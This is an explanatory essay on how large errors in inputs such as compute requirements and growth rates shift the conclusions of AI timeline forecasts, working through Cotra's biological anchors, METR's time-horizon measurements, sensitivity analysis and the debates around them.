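# Which AI risk arguments survive errors of several orders of magnitude

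## How an error in a number becomes an error in a conclusion

Arguments about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on forecasts of when AI will match people at most kinds of work, how fast it will improve after that, and how much harm to expect. These forecasts come from models and calculations, and many of the inputs are guesses. Published estimates of the yearly improvement in AI software range from about 1.1 times to about 300 times, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the evidence by the research group Epoch AI. Other inputs, such as the computation that a human-level AI would need, may be wrong by a factor of a million.

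Much of the debate about AI risk relies on ten models and calculations: Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors, METR's time horizons, the AI 2027 timelines model, the AI Futures Model, the Full Takeoff Model, estimates of a software intelligence explosion, Joseph Carlsmith's risk estimate, surveys of extinction risk, a cost-benefit analysis for people alive today, and expected-value calculations over the long-term future. Whether a wrong input changes the conclusion depends largely on where it enters the calculation.

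An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million. Researchers measure the computation used to train an AI model in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with fewer FLOP, so forecasters often use effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from these improvements. If a new method halves the FLOP an ability requires, a developer who uses as much computation as before has doubled its effective compute.

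A level parameter is an input that specifies a quantity at one time or a requirement to be reached, such as the FLOP needed for human-level AI. A growth parameter specifies how fast a quantity changes, as a yearly multiple or a doubling time. A threshold is a value of an input at which the conclusion changes in kind. For example, a disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person on average, and dies out if each infects fewer.

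### The date-shift rule

Suppose that AI reaches human level once a training run uses an amount R of effective compute. The largest run today uses C, and effective compute grows by G orders of magnitude a year. After t years it stands at

C × 10^(G × t)

Setting this equal to R and taking logarithms gives the wait:

t = log10(R / C) / G

Now let the true requirement be k times larger. The wait becomes log10(k × R / C) / G. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the date has moved by

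log10(k) / G years.

R and C cancel out, so for a given G, the change in the date depends only on the factor by which the requirement was wrong. At G = 1, a tenfold error moves the date by one year and a millionfold error moves it by six. At G = 0.25, the same errors move it by four and 24 years.

Actual growth rates cover most of that span. Training computation for leading language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, and chip performance per dollar by 0.17.

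| Growth (orders of magnitude a year) | Shift from a tenfold error | Shift from a millionfold error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 6 years |
| 0.7 (training computation) | 1.4 years | 8.6 years |
| 0.40 (new chip capacity) | 2.5 years | 15 years |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 24 years |
| 0.17 (chip performance per dollar) | 5.9 years | 35 years |

Software improvements add to this growth. The best guess in Epoch AI's review is that software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Effective compute is computation multiplied by software efficiency, so it grows by 1.7 orders of magnitude a year (0.7 from computation and 1 from software). At that rate, a millionfold error in the compute requirement shifts the date when it is met by about three and a half years. Across the interval for software, the shift ranges from two and a half to six years.

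An estimate of what human-level AI requires can be too low by a wider margin than it can be too high. If a model puts the requirement four orders of magnitude above the current level, but the true requirement is a million times smaller than the model's estimate, human-level AI should already exist.

Errors in the growth parameter work differently because G divides the entire distance. With twelve orders of magnitude to go and G = 1, the wait is twelve years. If G is half that, the wait is 24 years. An error in the requirement would cause the same delay only if the estimate were a trillion times too low. The longer the distance, the larger the error in the requirement needed to match a halving of G.

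### When growth slows

The rule assumes that G stays constant until AI reaches the requirement. If growth slows first, each order of magnitude after the slowdown takes more years than the rule predicts.

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) calculated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55 times a year, mostly because companies kept spending more. At that pace it would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. A 2028 system would then cost around $140 billion and a 2030 system $770 billion, which he thought implausible unless AI had crossed important capability thresholds by then. Once spending stops rising, computing power grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4 times a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase takes another 22 years. Someone who had underestimated the required computing power by a factor of 2,000 and assumed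 the old growth rate would continue would expect a delay of only six years. One commenter thought the later rate would be nearer 1.56 times a year, which would still make the delay about 17 years.

It is unclear whether or when this will happen. Spending has kept climbing, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year. The leading laboratories have grown faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. That share cannot keep rising indefinitely, and once it is large, their growth depends on chip production. However, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, found that on current trends the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the computation of the largest models in 2025.

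A slowdown also delays distant milestones more than near ones. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In their model, halving the growth of computation halves the growth of the time horizon. OpenAI's projections of its spending imply slower growth from about 2028. Under those projections, AI reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% success rate on the same tasks is delayed by seven years, because more of the progress needed to reach it falls in the slow period.

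### Expected harm and the point where a decision changes

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the stakes, so an error of a factor of k in either one changes the result by a factor of k, with no logarithm to reduce it. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths gives 1,000 expected deaths, but if the true chance is one in a thousand, the expected number is a million.

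An error in an estimate may not change the decision based on it. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million and the disaster it guards against would cost $1 trillion. The measure pays for itself if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than one in a million, its break-even probability. Someone who believes that it lowers the probability by one in a hundred can be overestimating by a factor of nearly ten thousand and still be right to buy it. If their estimate is two in a million, overestimating by a factor of three is enough to make buying it a mistake. Whether an error changes the decision depends on how far the estimate is from the break-even probability and on the direction of the error.

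Very small probabilities are fragile for a further reason. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk is only the risk given that the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". The full probability is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The chance that its argument has a flaw is one in a thousand, and so is the chance of catastrophe if it does. The risk from a flawed argument alone is therefore one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues argue that almost any alternative to an estimate this close to zero is higher, even though uncertainty about an argument could in principle lower a risk as easily as raise it. The same correction barely changes a moderate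 estimate, moving 10% to perhaps 10.001%. An estimate of 10% can also be at most ten times too low, since no probability exceeds one.

### Testing a model by changing its inputs

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much its output changes. In the simplest version, one-at-a-time analysis, the modeller moves each input in turn to its lowest and highest plausible values while keeping the others at their best estimates. Modellers often draw the results as a tornado diagram, a stack with one bar for each input. According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), most people outside the specialist field take "sensitivity analysis" to mean only this one-at-a-time method.

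Changing one input at a time misses how the inputs interact, as the date-shift rule shows. With four orders of magnitude to go and G = 1, the wait is four years. Raising the requirement a millionfold makes the wait ten years, six more than before. Cutting G to 0.25 instead makes it 16 years, twelve more than before. If both inputs are wrong together, ten orders of magnitude at 0.25 a year take 40 years. That is 36 extra years, twice the 18 that a reader of the tornado diagram might expect at worst from adding the two separate increases.

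Changing one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues represent all combinations of input values as a cube with the best estimates at its centre. One-at-a-time changes stay within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half the cube with three inputs, but only a quarter of one percent with ten. How wrong the answer is as a result depends on how strongly the inputs interact, and in a linear model they do not interact at all. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis in about a third. Fewer than one in ten of the papers used a clearly linear model.

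Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once, usually by Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, draws a random value for every input, runs the model, and repeats the draw and the run thousands of times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the output is. Saltelli and colleagues call this step "uncertainty analysis" and reserve "sensitivity analysis" for finding which inputs cause the spread. One common measure of an input's contribution is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if that input's true value were known.

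People still choose the ranges for a model's inputs. A cost-benefit study that shows both large losses and large gains is awkward to present, and Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may narrow the ranges until the result looks respectable. There is less need for this than it seems, because a spread of several orders of magnitude does not change a decision if all of it lies on one side of the threshold.

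### When the equations are wrong

All of these methods change the numbers but keep the equations. *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration* (2025) separates parametric uncertainty, which concerns the accuracy of the input data, from structural uncertainty, which concerns how well the equations represent the world. Even if a Monte Carlo simulation of the date-shift rule drew a million values of G, no run would contain a slowdown in 2028, because each run holds G constant. A wide enough range might include the right date by luck, but it would still misdate the milestones along the way.

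Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their time-horizon model is limited by its assumption that progress in algorithms depends on the computation available for experiments, with no separate role for the labour of human or AI researchers. Under this assumption, AI improving its own software cannot lead to runaway progress, whatever the parameter values.

Effective compute is based on the assumption that a software improvement saves the same fraction of computation at every scale. One experiment in Epoch AI's review compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older type of neural network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. These runs were far smaller than those for current models, but if the pattern holds at larger scales, part of what looks like software progress comes from growing computation,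 and slower growth in computation would also slow software progress. Adding 0.7 and 1 to get 1.7 would then be safe only while both trends continue.

One remedy is to turn a doubtful structural assumption into a parameter, for instance by adding the year of the slowdown as an input with its own range. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) recommends varying the mathematical relationships along with the numbers. Another remedy is to compare models built on different assumptions. Neither covers a possibility that nobody has thought of, and *Model Structural Inference using Local Dynamic Operators* (2018) notes that even a collection of models samples only some of the possible structures. Sometimes it is better to leave an analysis out. *Strategies to identify individuals with monogenic diabetes*, an economic evaluation of ways to find patients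 with inherited forms of diabetes, reports one-way and threshold analyses but omits a probabilistic analysis, on the ground that it could not fully capture the structural uncertainties and would therefore mislead.

Plain mistakes fit neither category. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real-world use. They also cite a Mars probe that NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

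### Dates, directions, rankings and decisions

How much an error matters also depends on the kind of conclusion. Dates are the most sensitive, since every error in a level or a growth rate moves them at least a little. They also depend on definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

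A direction is a conclusion about which way something goes, such as whether forecasts are moving earlier or later, or whether a feedback loop speeds up or dies away. In that survey, both medians had moved earlier since the previous survey, by 13 years and 48 years, so the direction was the same under either definition even though the dates were 69 years apart. Errors in level parameters often don't change a direction. For example, if G is constant and positive, effective compute eventually passes any finite requirement. But a small error in a growth parameter close to a threshold can reverse the direction.

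An error that affects every option equally doesn't change their ranking. If two measures cost the same and one lowers the probability of a given catastrophe twice as much as the other, that measure is better value for money whether the catastrophe would kill a million people or ten billion. But if the measures address different dangers, overestimating the death toll from one danger inflates the value of only the measure against it, which can change the ranking.

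Decisions change only at thresholds, so the same decision can hold across a range of forecast dates. Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on the date. They judge technical expertise in government and the capacity to evaluate AI systems to be worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Aggressive near-term safety requirements depend on an early date, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers depends on a late one. They call the difference between artificial general intelligence in 2027 and in 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence", but it matters for any measure that takes three years to put in place. They also concede in their summary that if the technology arrives within one to four years, events may overtake much of the preparation they describe.

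## Biological anchors: the compute needed for human-level AI

The best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s was *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She tried to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To do this, she estimated how many floating-point operations (FLOP) it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford that many. Nobody knew how many FLOP were needed, so she derived six estimates from biology, which she called anchors. The smallest and largest biological quantities behind them are 17 orders of magnitude apart.

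Ajeya Cotra's median date was 2052. By early 2026, people were debating dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and errors in growth rates explain most of the difference.

### From the brain to a training run

The calculation begins with the human brain. Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had estimated a few months earlier that it performs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP a second, according to Scott Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay *Biological Anchors*. The middle of that range comes from multiplying the brain's roughly 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, by about one spike a second at each synapse and about one FLOP per spike. Carlsmith set aside the computation that may happen inside dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals.

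Cotra then assumed that AI would need ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10^16 FLOP a second. She based this partly on comparisons between machines and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whom Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, objected that most of these comparisons have little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. The starting date matters because Cotra let the requirement fall from 2020 onwards as algorithms improved. If it had already been halving every two years since 2000, it would have been a thousand times lower by 2020 than she assumed.

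Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Cotra's formula for training was

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to do as much thinking as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, which Cotra put at about 3 × 10^14. K × P^α is the number of examples the model must learn from, with α at about 0.8. H is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds the model must act before there is feedback on how well it did. Feedback is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but may take years for one that runs a company. Cotra thought any horizon from one second to several years plausible and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. She treated short, medium and long horizons as separate anchors.

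This formula nearly doubles an error in the brain estimate, measured in orders of magnitude. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Carlsmith thought, F is ten times larger. A larger model also has more parameters and needs more examples, which multiplies the total by another 10^0.8. Training then takes about 60 times as many FLOP, and Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude for the brain becomes a range of about seven for training compute.

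The other three anchors use only part of this formula, or none of it. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. At 10^15 FLOP a second for 10^9 seconds, that is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised it by about three orders of magnitude, partly because AI models are trained on far more data than people learn from. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. In the genome anchor, the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10^8, but is trained on long tasks.

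The evolution anchor counts the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOP a second. She multiplied this by a population of 10^21 and by 10^16 seconds of evolution to get 10^41 FLOP. (Alexander later gave the figure as 10^45.)

| Anchor | Assumption | Central estimate in FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
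|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns roughly as a child does, at greater cost | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Few parameters, long tasks | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
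| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement exceeds the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own judgements. She also ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, and discounted those up to 10^27. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI, or at least earned a fortune while working towards it. In the last row, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined distribution still spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

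### When a developer could afford it

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. At that price, a training run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, which Alexander put at about twenty times all the money in the world. Three trends would make such a run affordable.

Cotra projected that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this figure would then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Cotra also projected that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the FLOP required every two to three years, until the total reduction reached two to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. Combining these projections gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

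In 2022, Alexander tested the result by changing several inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet. He quadrupled the lifetime anchor's weight, gave the genome anchor no weight, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth, and slowed the fall in computing prices. He also made algorithms improve faster, halving the compute requirement every 18 months. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This made the forecast look robust, but the test barely changed the combined growth rate, because the faster algorithms more than offset the slower price trend.

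### The growth rates that were too low

Alexander revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), using figures that John Crox had compiled from Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Computation alone accounted for a factor of 3.6, and better algorithms for a factor of 3.0. The forecast for effective compute and the actual growth in computation are both 3.6, either by coincidence or because of an error.

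Both forecasters came close on spending and on the price of computation, but they didn't account for training runs getting longer. Their largest error was in algorithms, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200% a year.

By the date-shift rule, an increase of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at 3.6 times a year and about 12 years at 10.7 times. Counting from 2020, that gives 2042 and 2032. The ten-year difference is only half of the error that Alexander set out to explain, because 3.6 is too high for most of the period Cotra was forecasting. After 2025, she has spending growing 1.4 times a year, prices improving 1.3 times and algorithms improving 1.3 to 1.4 times, which multiplies to about 2.5. Crox's own figure for Davidson's original settings is also about 2.5. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years, which gives 2050,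 close to Cotra's median. At the observed rate of 10.7 times a year, the requirement would have to be 19 orders of magnitude higher to move the date from 2032 to 2050.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019 the best model needed 44 times less, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She argued that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system nobody has built yet, which might also need progress on several separate problems. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model, and that many readers would want to change it.

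The slower rate was only part of the mistake, because a halving every 16 months is an improvement of 1.7 times a year, well below 3.0. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the available savings. Even 3.0 may be too low, since Epoch AI's more recent best guess for software is tenfold a year.

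Wrong growth rates can also make the forecast too late. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022, predicted several of the quantities that Cotra's model uses. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their predictions into the model. With Cotra's anchors unchanged, the median moved from around 2050 to around 2090, mostly because the forecasters expected spending to grow more slowly and computing prices to fall more slowly. But they badly underestimated spending. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost more than they expected for the most expensive training run of 2024.

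### Which errors in the requirement cancel out

Alexander argues that the much-mocked anchors hardly affected the forecast. He says the highest and lowest cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change it. The table below shows when effective compute would reach each anchor if it grew at a constant rate from about 10^23 FLOP in 2020.

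| Anchor | 2.5 times a year | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2040 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2046 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2058 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2052 | 2037 |

The evolution anchor is millions of times larger than the medium-horizon anchor. Using it instead delays the date by six years if growth is 10.7 times a year, and by 16 years if growth is 2.5 times a year. With the medium-horizon anchor, the slower growth rate delays the date by 18 years compared with the faster one.

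The cancellation is largely a property of medians. In Cotra's weighting, 35% of the probability lies on anchors below the medium horizon and 35% on those above it or on none of them, so removing both sides leaves the median where it was. The median would also be the same if the evolution anchor were 10^45 instead of 10^41.

An error that several anchors share shifts them all in the same direction, so it does not cancel out. The lifetime anchor and all three horizon anchors depend on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP a second instead of 10^15, the horizon anchors all rise by 3.6 orders of magnitude and are reached nine years later at Cotra's growth rate, or three and a half years later at the observed rate. One forecaster replaced Cotra's distribution of compute requirements with a lower one, kept all her other inputs, and got a median of about 2030.

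Crox's new run of Davidson's model shows the same thing. That model adds AI speeding up AI research, and it originally put the full automation of the economy at around 2040. Alexander reports that it gives 2030 with Epoch AI's growth figures, but Crox had also changed a level parameter, the compute requirement. He judged that the AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, so he cut the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The new growth figures alone moved the date to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032. Both together gave late 2028, and an average over more and less favourable scenarios gave 2030.

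So the compute requirement mattered more in that update than the growth rate did. Reducing it by 3.7 orders of magnitude brought the date forward by eight years, close to the nine that the date-shift rule gives when compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. The requirement can matter, especially in a model where compute grows slowly, even though Alexander is right that the choice among Cotra's anchors made little difference to her median.

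### Objections to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody infers that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He argued that brains and computers use energy so differently that the comparison is worthless, and that the same is true of comparing their computation. In his words, which Alexander quotes, "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He also cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level AI by 2010. In 2008, computers reached the computing power Moravec had specified, but human-level AI did not follow.

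Second, Yudkowsky objected to the idea that algorithms improve at a steady rate. If the computation required halves every two or three years, the methods of 2006, given about 50 times more computation, should match any AI of 2021. He thought this was plainly false because the older methods could not have matched 2021's AI at any affordable scale. He expected human-level AI to come from new ideas, and to arrive sooner than Cotra did.

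Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra on the report, offered evidence from chess that partly supports each side. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about 50 times less computation than the winner did. With modern hardware, it could have spent well over 1,000 times less, so by that measure hardware contributed more. But software contributed far more to reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could not have reached it with any amount of computation. A constant yearly gain in efficiency is a better description of progress on tasks AI can already do than of the arrival of new abilities.

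Alexander replied in 2026 that no new paradigm had appeared and that progress had remained smooth and measurable. He did credit Yudkowsky with the right overall conclusion. Yudkowsky had argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, somebody would find better ones first, so the date would be earlier than Cotra's either way. Alexander thought existing methods had instead produced results sooner than expected.

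A critic of Alexander's essay thought this too generous to Cotra. The critic imagined an economist's forecast that gave a 10% chance to the return of Christ and another 10% to a gift of alien technology. The two might cancel out, the critic argued, but nobody would trust the 80% in between. The critic also counted reasoning models, which use extra computation while answering, as the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably took only a few times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander had considered the shift to reasoning models too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude.

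The critic is right that cancelling errors are not evidence for the medium-horizon anchor. With corrected growth rates, that anchor gives a date of about 2031, and nobody can check before then whether the estimate was good or just lucky. The lifetime anchor has already been tested, because effective compute passed it in about 2025. This did not produce transformative AI, much as Cotra expected.

The blogger Nostalgebraist made a narrower complaint, that an elaborate model could depend on one or two inputs that had received little attention. He was thinking mainly of Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the price of computation. His more important point turned out to be one he made almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms came from a single paper on image classifiers.

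Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, identified a related flaw. Cotra gave the compute requirement a very wide distribution but used fixed rates for prices and algorithms, so only a low anchor could produce an early date. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. Growth rates ranging from 2.5 to 10.7 times a year would have produced dates from 2031 to 2049 with the medium-horizon anchor alone. Hobbhahn also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, though he had two more years of data.

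In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticism. He doubted that anyone would build transformative AI in one enormous training run, and noted that the model leaves out obstacles such as finding suitable training data. He used the model to set limits on reasonable belief. He argued that by 2060 developers could afford almost any training run that anyone had thought necessary, so it would be mildly surprising if transformative AI had not arrived. He put the chance at 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. For 2036, he put it at 10% or more and had little sympathy for estimates above 50%.

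The late limits have held up better than the early one, because faster growth only strengthens the argument that computation will be plentiful by 2060. The upper limit for 2036 depended on the long-horizon anchor staying out of reach until well after that year. At the observed growth rate, effective compute reaches that anchor in 2035, so even a forecast meant only to set bounds can fail because of an error in a growth rate.

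### If growth in computation slows

Epoch AI estimates that training computation grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six times. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The supply of chips has grown more slowly. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth in the world's total AI computing capacity at about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts it at 2.6 times in the most recent year. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that chip sales have grown at their present rate of 2.5 times a year only since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

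Part of the difference comes from longer training runs, whose length has grown 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, a limit that leading developers would reach around 2027. After that, training computation would grow about 3.6 times a year unless developers added chips faster. They may well do so for a while. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI estimates, however, that OpenAI's data centre plans imply a slight slowdown, from growth of 3 times a year between 2023 and 2025 to about 2.5 times a year up to 2027.

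The next table applies the date-shift rule to five possible growth rates. The first four rows keep Crox's figure of 3.0 for algorithms. The last row assumes that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to computation, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues.

| What drives training computation | Growth in effective compute | Delay from a thousandfold error | Gap between short- and long-horizon anchors |
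|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend (5 times a year) | 15 times a year | 2.6 years | 6 years |
| Training runs stop getting longer (3.6 times) | 10.7 times | 2.9 years | 7 years |
| Chip sales only (2.5 times) | 7.5 times | 3.4 years | 8 years |
| Chip performance per dollar only (1.5 times) | 4.4 times | 4.6 years | 11 years |
| The same, with algorithms slowing too | 1.9 times | 10.5 years | 24 years |

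The choice of anchor matters fairly little in the first three rows. Even if training computation grew no faster than chip sales, a thousandfold error would move the date by less than three and a half years. The choice matters more if spending levels off, and a great deal if progress in algorithms depends on computation. In the last row, the gap of seven orders of magnitude between the short- and long-horizon anchors moves the date by almost 25 years.

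A slowdown would also affect the anchors unequally. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year until 2028 and 1.9 a year after that, it still reaches the short-horizon anchor in 2028. But the medium-horizon anchor moves from 2031 to 2039, and the long-horizon anchor from 2035 to 2052. The median still lies near the medium-horizon anchor, so Alexander's test of dropping all the others would again change little. For someone planning for the whole range of dates, though, it would now matter a great deal which anchor was right.

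## METR's time horizons: a tenfold measurement error

Cotra had to guess how much computation human-level AI would need. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, avoids that guess by measuring the length of the tasks AI can complete and extending the trend. When it published its first results in March 2025, METR argued that its forecasts would hold up even if the measurements were wrong by a factor of ten. The arithmetic was right, but the growth rate then changed, which moved the forecast dates further than a tenfold error would have.

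### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 AI models on 170 tasks, most in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and rewriting a financial program to run 30 times faster on a graphics chip takes eight hours.

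METR paid skilled professionals to do the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate if there are no usable times. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. A March 2026 note from METR sets out the formula, which is equivalent to

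p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Suppose h is one hour and β is 0.86. The model then succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks, which makes its 80% horizon 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio, with 80% horizons about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

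A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people an hour, not to how long the AI works. AI models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon means even odds of success across one-hour tasks overall, not on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

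Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes. If that trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

Growth has been faster since then. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest results, published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), cover much longer tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double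 every 3.6 months.

### What a tenfold error does to the dates

METR made its robustness claim in a blog post with the same title as the paper, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It held that a tenfold error in the measurements would move arrival dates by only about two years. This is the date-shift rule with growth expressed as a doubling time:

shift = log2(k) × doubling time

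A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings. At seven months per doubling, these take 23 months, so METR's figure is right. They take 13 months at four months per doubling, and 12 months at the latest rate.

Kwa and colleagues also claimed that, even with a tenfold error, in under a decade AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people days or weeks. If their horizons were ten times too long, AI would reach the one-month horizon between late 2030 and early 2033, before the decade ends in March 2035. The claim would hold even with a hundredfold error.

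If METR's measured time horizons were a million times too long, AI systems would need about 20 more doublings to reach a one-month horizon. At seven months per doubling, that is a delay of 11.6 years, which would put the one-month horizon in the early 2040s. At four months per doubling, the delay would be 6.6 years.

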